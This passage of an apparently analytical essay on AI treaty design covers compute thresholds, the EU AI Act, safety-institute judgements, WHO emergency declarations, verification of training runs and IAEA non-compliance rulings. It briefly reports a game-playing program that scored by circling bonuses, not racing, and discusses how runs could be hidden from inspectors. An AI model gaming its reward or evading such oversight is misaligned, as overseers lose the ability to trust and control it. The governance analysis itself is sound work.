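| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli) | 6.4×10²² | 5.0 |
| 3-fold (the MIRI draft) | 3.7×10²² | 4.2 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 4.6×10²¹ | 2.6 |
| 60-fold (MIRI's catch-up estimate) | 4.6×10¹⁸ | 1.1 |

A sixtyfold rate is unlikely to last for three years, but even at the slowest rate in the table, the ban would reach the monitoring line after five years.

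All these rates reflect unrestricted research. The draft tries to slow the decay by banning research that makes training more efficient and by restricting monitored runs to a list of approved techniques. If that worked, the threshold would stay meaningful for longer, but only because officials were judging which research to forbid. That judgement is much harder than determining whether a run exceeded 10²⁴.

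Every lasting cut to the limit also needs a decision that either Council member can block. Either member can also block an increase, but a government that wants a weaker treaty doesn't need one, because the treaty weakens if the limit stays the same while the technology advances.

Drafters could reverse this by writing a schedule into the text, under which the limit falls to a third of its level every year unless the Council agrees otherwise. A government that wanted a looser limit would then need its rival's consent. The schedule would apply itself, but it would depend on the drafters' forecast of how quickly computation needs fall. If those needs fell to a sixth each year, the limit would be eight times too high after three years, and if progress stalled, the treaty would ban more and more harmless work. Negotiators could instead tie the limit to measured progress, but published estimates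 run from 2.5 to 60, so the limit would depend on who chose the estimate.

### Governance misspecification

The decay of a compute limit is one example of what *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls governance misspecification, in which a rule fails because the proxy it relies on does not serve its purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that it would collect them by racing. The program scored higher by circling through the same bonuses, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race.

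In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path and came down before completing a circuit. The missile could evade American early-warning radar, but it was lawful because, on the usual reading, an object is in orbit only once it has completed a circuit. The phrase "in orbit" was precise enough for Soviet engineers to know what they could still build. Twelve years after the treaty, the Soviet government agreed to wording that covered the missile.

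American export controls on supercomputers are a closer parallel to a compute limit. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and foreign firms were selling them. The Clinton administration raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, eventually to 85,000 million. By then anyone could link cheap machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept the same metric until 2006. Between revisions, the limit determined which sales were restricted. At each revision, officials had to weigh national security against the interests of American manufacturers.

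A fixed compute threshold for AI can be too strict and too lax at once. As chips get cheaper, more developers of fairly ordinary models cross it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models is growing fivefold a year. Meanwhile, better algorithms allow dangerous models to stay below the threshold. Changing the threshold to reduce one problem makes the other worse.

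*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer proxies, stating the rule's purpose in its text, reviewing it regularly and updating it fast. Its best example of a fast update comes from US chip export controls. In 2022 the Commerce Department required licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its chips to fit under the limits. In October 2023 the department announced a ban on the modified chips, which took effect within a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised to control any further redesign "the very next day". She could promise this because one government was acting alone, whereas under MIRI's draft two rivals would have to agree to an update.

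All of these remedies also give somebody more discretion. A statement of purpose, for instance, would let a tribunal find that the company that improves its model in five small rounds had evaded the treaty. It would also help a government argue that the parties never meant to ban some enormous but harmless training run. It is difficult for drafters to make the threshold both more faithful to its purpose and more automatic.

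Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that special rules for new technology turn out to be brittle and displace long-standing legal principles. That is a reasonable worry within one country, where courts can extend old principles to new machines case by case. The United States and China have no shared court to do this, so each government would interpret the principles for itself.

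### The European Union's rebuttable number

The European Union's AI Act combines a number with openly granted discretion. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which models fall into this group, as follows:

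- The Act covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The total includes later fine-tuning and the computation spent on generating artificial training data, so splitting a run into rounds does not help.
- The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will.
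- With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.
- The Commission may designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, judging by criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
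- A developer whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.
- The Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes, although the European Parliament and the member governments can object.

Only the duty to notify comes close to applying itself. Honest officials could easily disagree about whether a model is exceptional, or whether a smaller one is its equal. The 10²⁵ threshold mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case. The developer of a model above it must convince the Commission that the model is safe enough to leave out, while the Commission must find grounds for including a model below it, and the developer can challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

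This design deals fairly well with decay. If a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can designate it without waiting for anyone to change the number. But the design also gives the Commission both powers from the previous section's invented example, in which adding prohibitions to a rule reduced losses and granting exemptions increased them. How readily the Commission accepts developers' arguments for exemption could matter more than the 10²⁵ threshold.

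A treaty could copy the AI Act's text more easily than the institutions that enforce it. The EU's members had accepted the Commission and the Court of Justice decades before the Act, while the United States and China would have to create a body with the power to reject their own companies' arguments. They would also have more to lose from its mistakes, because a country would lose a model that the body wrongly stopped, while a developer that the Commission wrongly classifies has to do extra testing and paperwork.

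### The 150-kiloton limit

MIRI's commentary cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for numerical caps. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it until 1990, but both said they would observe the limit from 1976.

Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Applying even this numerical limit therefore required someone to judge whether a breach was slight and unintended.

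The larger problem was determining the size of an explosion. Each side used distant seismometers to measure the magnitude of the shock from the other's tests. To convert magnitude into yield, an analyst needs a formula that suits the local rock. American scientists knew their own test site in Nevada best, where hot rock beneath the surface absorbs part of the shock. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on colder rock that carries the shock further.

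A small error in this correction produces a large error in the estimated yield. Magnitude rises by about 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield, and an explosion of the same size registers about 0.4 higher in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. An analyst who ignored the difference would overestimate a Soviet yield by a factor of 10 to the power 0.4/0.8, or about 3.2. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 475.

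From 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests had likely violated the 150-kiloton limit. Many seismologists thought the administration was using too small a correction for the rock at the Soviet test site, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet record consistent with the limit. The disagreement was about a constant in the formula for estimating yield, not about what 150 kilotons meant, and the higher estimates suited officials who opposed further limits on testing.

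In a joint experiment in August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its site, using a cable buried close to the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists can calculate the yield from the wave's speed. A new protocol then gave each side the right to take such measurements at the other's larger tests. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October.

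The two governments took 16 years to agree on how to measure a quantity that physics defines exactly. Computation is easier to measure from inside a data centre, which keeps records, but an outside observer faces a similar problem. The observer would have to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the duration of the run and the share of their capacity in use. If that share could be anything from 30 to 50 per cent, even an observer who knew everything else could not tell a lawful run of 0.8×10²⁴ FLOP from a forbidden one of 1.3×10²⁴. A rival government could believe the higher figure until inspectors gained access.

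### AI agents that obey a treaty

Some legal scholars hope that AI itself could apply a treaty's text. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and design them to follow instructions unless an action would breach a designated treaty. An agent that managed a government's data centre, for example, would refuse to start a run above the treaty's limit, whoever gave the order. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) surveys the wider field, in which researchers use legal rules and methods to decide how AI systems should behave.

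If the technology worked, states could make more credible commitments in advance, because the agents would not help a minister who wanted to cheat. This would address disobedience, but it would leave open who interprets the treaty.

Where the text is unclear, the agent has to interpret it. *Treaty-Following AI* considers two ways to guide the agent. The agent could apply the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which require an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Or the states could write special rules of interpretation and set up arbitral bodies for the difficult cases, which would openly leave the judgement in those cases to arbitrators.

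The first option gives the discretion to whoever builds the agent. If a company split its training into five small rounds, as in the earlier example, an agent that went by ordinary meaning might allow each round, while one that put more weight on the treaty's purpose might refuse the second. Both readings are defensible, so the developer's choice of training examples could decide between them. If Washington and Beijing each trained their own agents, each could end up with one that judged its own side's reading to be better. The Vienna Convention also lets the parties' later practice affect what a treaty means, so someone would have to keep the agents informed of that practice.

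A shared agent that both governments had tested and neither could alter alone would do better. It would treat similar cases the same way, and each side could test it on thousands of hypothetical runs before signing. That would settle many borderline cases in advance without the governments having to write them all down, which is about as close as a treaty could come to applying itself. They would still need a way to correct the agent when it made a decision neither expected, and any power to correct it would also allow them to change the rule.

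Guenther, in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, questions the hope behind such systems that AI could work out exactly what the law requires of each person in each situation and block everything else. Many people would accept a machine that blocks too much if it enforced a ban on catastrophic training runs. Governments would probably be less willing, because they could not lawfully overrule the machine in an emergency its designers had not foreseen. If they kept an override, they would have to agree on who could use it. A government determined to train a forbidden model could also give the job to human engineers, or to an agent that had never been taught the treaty.

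## Who decides that a system is too dangerous

Even if an AI agent applied a compute limit perfectly, the limit would only identify the models that need a closer look. Someone would still have to examine each model and decide whether work on it was too dangerous to continue. At present, the company building the model usually does this.

### Developers that judge themselves

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, each company describes dangerous capabilities in advance, tests its models for them, and says which safeguards it will add if it finds them. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a committee of the company's board can reverse the decision, with no government vote at any stage.

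The highest risk level in OpenAI's framework is "Critical". For cyberattacks, that means a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and in September it declared that the model had. The second statement requires positive evidence, while the first requires only uncertainty. OpenAI could decide for itself which standard makes a safety rule apply, but a treaty would have to specify it.

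The declaration shows that a company can make an adverse finding about its own product. But it is weaker evidence of impartiality than it looks, because customers and investors also learn from the finding that the model is extremely capable.

A company can also change the consequences of a finding. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to make them safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026 without needing the consent of any government or rival. Anthropic had more freedom than Hart's scorer, who can't rewrite the scoring rule. A state that wanted to drop a similar pledge from a treaty would have to persuade the other parties, withdraw or break the law.

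*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that developers claim to be better at testing their own models because they know best how to make the models perform. But a developer has a conflict of interest when it designs tests that could reveal dangers in its own product, so many researchers want outsiders to do the testing.

### Three proposals for an outside judge

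Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which government safety institutes would test models and require a pause if they found the risk unacceptable. MIRI's draft treaty gives the decision to American and Chinese inspectors before a training run and to the Coalition Technical Body during the run. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave decisions about individual models to each country's own regulator.

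| Proposal | What the judges see | Who appoints or dismisses them | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | The model's inner workings, and sometimes the developer's written case that it is safe | The proposal does not say; governments control today's institutes | Nobody formally, but each state has to carry out the pause |
| MIRI draft | All training code and data, the planned computation, and saved copies of the model on request | The Executive Council appoints and can recall the Technical Body's head; inspectors represent their governments | Either country's inspectors can block a run; either Council member can veto the Technical Body |
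| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Regulators see the plans and tests for each model; the international body sees how well the regulators work | Each state appoints its regulator; the organisation's governing body could elect its staff | Nobody abroad can cancel a licence, but the organisation can refuse to certify the country |

### Safety institutes and the burden of proof

Under the conditional treaty, the institutes would set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. They would then test each model above the threshold at intervals during training, with access to at least some of the model's internal workings.

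The proposal contains two standards that can give different answers. Under the first, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Under the second, states should ensure a pause if the institutes determine that it does. If safety tests are inconclusive, the institutes may be neither convinced that the model is safe nor able to determine that it is dangerous. Training should then stop under the first standard but may continue under the second.

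Evaluations would probably often be inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, and they note that rewording a test can significantly change a model's score. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory. Righetti therefore wants tests whose results would persuade policymakers that a pause was justified, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with the model could make such a weapon.

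Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed the global compute cap, would instead require developers to show that their models are safe, as other high-risk industries do. They accept that nobody can yet show this fully. With today's methods, most training would continue if the institutes had to prove danger, but much of it would stop if developers had to prove safety. The drafters' choice of who bears the burden of proof would therefore settle many cases before anyone tested a model, giving the drafters a good deal of the discretion that the treaty appears to give to scientists.

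A numerical threshold could make "unacceptable" more precise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, aims for new reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. Engineers can estimate that chance because they have extensive data on how pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on how a model might escape human control, so an institute's estimate of that probability would mostly reflect its experts' opinions.

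#### Whose institute it is

Some tests require secret information about a model, so the institutes may be able to run them only on models developed in their own countries. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect that institutes would have to recognise one another's results. An American institute would then judge American models and a Chinese one Chinese models. China had no official national institute when they wrote, but five Chinese institutions together did similar work, so the Chinese government would also have to choose which of them would judge the models.

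Governments can influence their AI safety institutes without overruling a finding. Britain's institute is part of a government department. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. A government that disliked its institute's view of acceptable risk could appoint a new director or rewrite the mandate.

So the conditional treaty would mostly move the decision from ministers to specialists who work for them. That could still matter, because a minister who wanted a training run to continue would have to ignore a written finding by the government's own experts, and opponents at home and rivals abroad could use that against him. A treaty could make the finding harder to influence by requiring a foreign institute to take part in each test. The British and American institutes did something like this voluntarily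 in 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

### Inspectors from a rival government

Under MIRI's draft, the host country must report the training code, the data and the planned computation to the Technical Body before any run large enough to need permission. The Technical Body's staff can refuse the run solely because they do not get enough access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the site must then both approve the run in writing.

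The inspectors check that the code uses only approved techniques. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also lets American or Chinese inspectors withhold approval or demand changes, and it lists no permitted grounds for doing so, which gives them strong discretion in Dworkin's sense. A Chinese inspector could refuse an American run over a tariff dispute, and an American inspector could do the same in return. A French company would also need both countries' approval, although France would have no inspector and no seat on the initial Council.

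Once a run has started, the Technical Body can ask for saved copies of the model. If monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a standard about as vague as "dangerous", it can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to resume.

The Council members' veto causes a bigger problem, because the draft doesn't exempt pause orders from it. Either government can stop a run before it starts, but can also keep one going by vetoing an order to pause it. A government has the strongest motive to do that when the model turns out to be unexpectedly powerful, which is also when a pause matters most.

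Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose each country's inspectors wrongly approve 1 in 5 dangerous runs, independently of the other's. Both would then approve only 1 in 25, so the permit stage would stop 96 per cent of dangerous runs. If each also wrongly refused 1 in 10 safe runs, the permit stage would block 19 per cent of safe runs. If the Technical Body then recognised 4 in 5 of the dangerous runs that got through, and Washington or Beijing vetoed half of its pause orders, the pause stage would stop only 40 per cent of those runs. Drafters could fix this by requiring permits to be renewed at several points during training, so that a run would need both countries' approval to continue.

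The Technical Body's Director-General serves a four-year term and can serve a second. Under the Council's consensus rule, neither Washington nor Beijing can dismiss the Director-General alone, but either can prevent a second term. A Director-General who hoped to be reappointed would have reason to avoid angering either government. A single longer term would remove that incentive.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another version of the treaty, in which an international agency reviews the runs and they do not need separate American and Chinese approval. A run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, but a state can appeal against excessive delay. The agency keeps the details of lawful runs confidential, whereas the Technical Body passes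 information about declared runs to the United States and China.

An agency with its own staff would have less reason than a rival government to refuse a safe training run. But both governments would have to trust it, and MIRI's researchers wrote the version with national inspectors for two countries that do not trust each other. If the agency is short of staff, treating its silence as approval favours the developer, while requiring written approval favours caution.

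### Certifying the regulator instead of the model

Trager and colleagues want foreigners to have no access to the models. Their scheme would require each country to license the development and deployment of models above a compute limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A company would tell its national regulator how it planned to train a model and what data and hardware it intended to use, and would submit a risk evaluation done by itself or a third party.

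The International AI Organization would check whether a country had put the international standards into law and could enforce them. It would probably also look at results, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. The task force assesses each country's system against 11 outcomes and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

The scheme's main attraction is that it protects secrets. Several historians and political scientists believe that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets, and governments with leading AI companies would have the same worry. Countries without the expertise to regulate AI could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, which would also make their assurances more convincing. Hans Blix, a former head of the atomic agency, compared its inspections to those of a lift company, and doubted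 that people would trust a sign as much if it said the building's owner had inspected the lift.

In the United States and China, however, each country's own regulator would decide whether its models were too dangerous, and no foreign official could reverse the decision. The organisation would judge only each country's regulatory system as a whole. That works reasonably well in aviation, where a negligent regulator tends to leave a trail of poor maintenance records and minor accidents. It would work less well if a competent regulator licensed 30 models properly and then, under pressure from the president, licensed one that was far too dangerous, because the country's overall record would look excellent until something went wrong.

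The organisation would also struggle to judge its most powerful members. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the atomic agency does for leading nuclear states. The United States and China would then help govern the body that assessed their regulators. Trager and colleagues admit that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or atomic power. They also leave open whether the organisation should belong to the UN, be independent, or be a partnership with companies and charities.

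Other governments could reach their own conclusions. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign aviation regulators against international standards and can ban airlines based in countries that fall short. In 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian airliner that had taken off there crashed in Sinai. Each government made its own judgement, guided by a common standard. An AI certification scheme that worked the same way would spread discretion among many importing countries.

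The scheme also covers only civilian AI, excluding systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. A government whose leading company was about to fail the licensing test could take over the project and so exempt it from the rules. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include military models, which would prevent this but make the treaty much harder to negotiate.

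### How the WHO decides that an outbreak is an emergency

The World Health Organization offers one of the best tests of whether experts can take such a decision out of politics. Its International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state, define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General decides whether an event meets this definition, but must consider information from the affected state, a decision chart in the regulations, the scientific evidence and the advice of a committee of outside experts. The Director-General also chooses those experts. Member states elect the Director-General for a five-year term, but no state can veto a declaration.

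The Director-General has discretion in both of Dworkin's weak senses, because applying the standard requires judgement and the Director-General's decision is final. An AI treaty that let scientists stop training runs would probably try to create a similar office.

#### Ebola in 2019

The Democratic Republic of the Congo reported an outbreak of Ebola in August 2018. The expert committee met in October 2018 and in April and June 2019, and each time advised against declaring an international emergency. By the June meeting, there had been more than 2,000 cases, and the disease had reached Uganda. The committee's acting chair said there was little to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. Members feared that other countries would close their borders and restrict trade, which would damage the Congolese economy and the response to the disease. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom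 Ghebreyesus, followed the committee's advice each time. By 17 July 2019, more than 1,600 people had died. That day, the committee changed its advice after a case in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border, and Tedros declared an emergency.

The committee's fear was reasonable, but it mainly concerned whether a declaration would do harm, while the question under the legal definition was whether the event was an emergency. The experts let the likely consequences of their finding affect the finding itself, as politicians often do. Scientists at an AI safety institute would be tempted to do the same if they knew that a finding of "unacceptable risk" would halt a project worth billions and give a rival country time to catch up.

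#### Mpox in 2022

In 2022, Tedros declared mpox, then called monkeypox, a global health emergency although most of his advisers opposed it. His advisory committee first considered the outbreak in June and advised against a declaration, and the WHO followed that advice, according to BioPharm International's *WHO Declares Monkeypox Spread a Global Health Emergency* (2022). When the committee met again on 21 July, its members failed to reach a consensus (WHO, 2022). Nine opposed a declaration and six supported it, according to Dawn's *Monkeypox outbreak constitutes global health emergency*.

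Two days after the meeting, Tedros declared an emergency anyway, saying that the outbreak met the legal criteria. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak* reported more than 16,000 cases in over 75 countries and territories. DW's *Monkeypox* (2022) noted that no head of a UN health agency had previously made such a decision without a consensus.

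The vote is strong evidence against the claim that binding law removes political discretion. Fifteen specialists applied the same definition to the same outbreak and split almost evenly, even though they served as experts rather than government representatives. The episode also shows the value of letting one person make the final decision, because under a consensus rule like that of MIRI's Executive Council, the WHO would have made no declaration in July 2022.

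#### Consistency and the new rules

Lucia Mullen and colleagues reviewed 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks (*BMJ Global Health*, 2020) and found that the committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently and failed to explain which ones an outbreak met. Constitutionalists expect much more from public reasons, because it is hard to hold a committee to its past reasoning if it doesn't say which criterion was decisive. An AI treaty could require judges to answer each part of the legal test separately and publish any dissents.

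Tedros said after the mpox decision that the process needed to be "sharpened", according to Infection Control Today's *Without Consensus WHO Declares Monkeypox Global Health Emergency*. Governments agreed on changes on 1 June 2024, after two years of negotiations that the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes as intense. The amended rules took effect for most states in September 2025, although the United States had rejected them.

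The World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that requires a rapid international response and has spread widely within several states, overwhelmed their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. This definition is more detailed than the older one, but someone must still judge what counts as "high risk" or "substantial". The Assembly also asked the Director-General to develop a risk assessment method for these decisions and to review it regularly with member states. This gave governments some influence over the method, though the Director-General still makes the final decision on each outbreak.

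Governments can tolerate that arrangement partly because a declaration obliges them to do very little. It allows the Director-General to issue temporary, non-binding recommendations, for example on travel. Under the conditional treaty, a finding by the safety institutes would create a duty to stop a training run. The United States and China would then have far more reason to control who made that finding, or to insist on a veto like the one in MIRI's draft.

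## Who decides that a treaty has been broken, and whether penalties can be automatic

Governments also fight over who decides whether one of them has broken a treaty in force. An accusation starts with a fact, such as how much electricity a building uses, from which an analyst infers what is probably happening inside. A body with legal authority then decides whether this is a breach, and someone decides on the penalty. Better technology can improve the measurements and inferences, but the treaty has to settle who rules on a breach and what the consequences are.

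### What inspectors could measure and what they would infer

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must establish that declared training runs happened as described, that those runs obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. A careful cheat will exploit the weakest check, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance that this check detects the cheating.

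At a declared site, inspectors could count the chips, meter the power, log the data that passes between machines, and re-run random pieces of a training run to see whether they get the same result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect raw evidence of how a cluster used its chips, but leaves to later analysis the question of whether that use complied with the rules.

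Inspectors cannot observe that a forbidden run did not happen, so they would have to infer it from the computing time left unexplained. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a site runs 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 95 per cent of that time. At 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 performs about 1.4×10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the remaining 36,000 hours could hide a run of about 5×10²² FLOP, five times the level at which MIRI's draft requires permission. The operator may truthfully say that the chips were idle or broken, but to rule out an unapproved run, inspectors would have to account for slightly more than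 99 per cent of the hours.

Hidden sites are harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that the search for them is the first check to fail as dangerous training needs fewer chips. They cite Epoch AI's finding that public sources reveal which buildings house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although that search covered only large facilities. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent of top speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking new chips, because only a few companies can make them. If tracking worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

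An alarm can also be false. Suppose that 1 site in 50 is cheating, and that a test catches 90 per cent of cheating sites but also flags 5 per cent of honest ones. Out of 1,000 sites, the test would flag 18 cheating sites and 49 honest ones, so the chance that a flagged site was cheating would be only 27 per cent. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flagged the site, the chance would rise to 87 per cent. That is just short of the 90 per cent that Baker and colleagues give as an example of the certainty a verifier might consider sufficient. Someone has to choose that standard of proof, and a government that wanted to protect an ally would choose a higher one.

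*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the methods best suited to treaties mostly need more research or remain speculative, while those available now would be of limited use for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start fairly soon. An early treaty would therefore depend heavily on testimony, which takes more judgement to assess than a power meter reading.

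Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site, use more intrusive methods, demand that chips be switched off temporarily, or impose a partial penalty. The list is sensible, but someone has to decide when the evidence justifies the next step and whom to blame, since a company may have deceived its own government. Baker and colleagues suggest making governments report violations on their territory, so that silence would count as a sign of complicity, but this would also make an official who honestly missed a violation look guilty.

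### Inspections that go ahead unless someone stops them

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, any nine of the other 39 members can let the inspection proceed by not voting to stop it.

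*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* models its challenge inspections on this procedure but reverses the voting rule. Under MIRI's draft, an inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, and neither the United States nor China has to abstain when accused. The accused party must also approve the members of the inspection team, so it could obstruct an inspection even after agreeing to it. The United States and China could jointly send inspectors to a French data centre, but neither could have the other's data centres inspected over its objection. If the Council grew, each new member would also have a veto.

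The draft partly makes up for this by having each of the two governments run its own verification effort. The Coalition Technical Body must give both of them everything it learns, and no party may interfere with another's satellites. Each government could therefore decide for itself whether the other had broken the treaty, but it might have to do so without seeing evidence that was inside a building.

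The draft sets a stricter deadline than the chemical convention. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's call. The convention lets the inspected state keep inspectors outside for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, and then lets it cover sensitive equipment and papers. A company could delete a model's files in far less than 108 hours.

No state has used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection procedure, although its voting rule strongly favours the accuser. The United States has accused both Russia and Iran of violating the convention without requesting an inspection. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned of the site. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because someone has moved the evidence, the accused will claim to have been cleared. The accused might also retaliate with a request of its own. Members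 can quietly ask for clarification instead. A first request would also look more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused.

The drafters took most of the discretion away from the Council, but a government still had to decide whether to accuse another and request an inspection. The procedure may deter some violations without being used, but the lack of requests alone isn't evidence that it does. An AI treaty could avoid part of the problem by choosing some sites for inspection at random every year, so that no government had to accuse another.

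### Whether the atomic agency treats like cases alike

The International Atomic Energy Agency has had to decide several times whether a state broke its promise to declare all its nuclear material. Under its statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to a Board of 35 governments. The Board must call on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report it to the UN Security Council. The statute doesn't define non-compliance, so the Board has to judge whether it has occurred, but on paper it has no choice about reporting it.

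In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. They had also separated a little plutonium in 1982. That November, the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called the failure to report these activities a matter of "serious concern", but it did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council. Egypt had also failed to report nuclear material and experiments over many years, and the Board responded in much the same way in early 2005.

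Iran's concealment was far larger. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had hidden a centrifuge programme for 18 years. The Board deplored this, but avoided finding Iran non-compliant while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with it, after it had agreed to suspend enrichment. Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005. In September the Board voted by 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, that the failures described in the 2003 report constituted non-compliance. It waited until February 2006 to have the matter reported to the Security Council.

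The breach that the Board found in 2005 was nearly two years old. The new development was Iran's abandonment of a voluntary suspension that its safeguards agreement did not require. The Board had used the threat of a finding as a bargaining tool. This may have been wise diplomacy, but it is hard to reconcile with a legal duty to report non-compliance.

The different outcomes are defensible, since South Korea and Egypt had worked with small quantities and cooperated once the matter came out, while Iran had built an industrial programme and repeatedly misled inspectors. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department until 2005, nevertheless argued that the Board should have found South Korea and Egypt non-compliant too. Libya's case supports him. In 2004 the Board found that Libya had broken its agreement, praised it for giving up its weapons programme, and reported it to the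 Security Council for information only. The Board could have done the same with South Korea, which would have kept the legal standard consistent and still spared a cooperative state. Washington's friendship with South Korea and Egypt and its hostility to Iran may also explain the difference, but there are too few cases to separate that explanation from the others.

On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the Board again found Iran non-compliant for failing since 2019 to explain undeclared nuclear material at several sites. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against. The Board did not immediately refer the matter to the Security Council. Inspectors had supplied the evidence, but governments decided when it amounted to a breach and what to do next.

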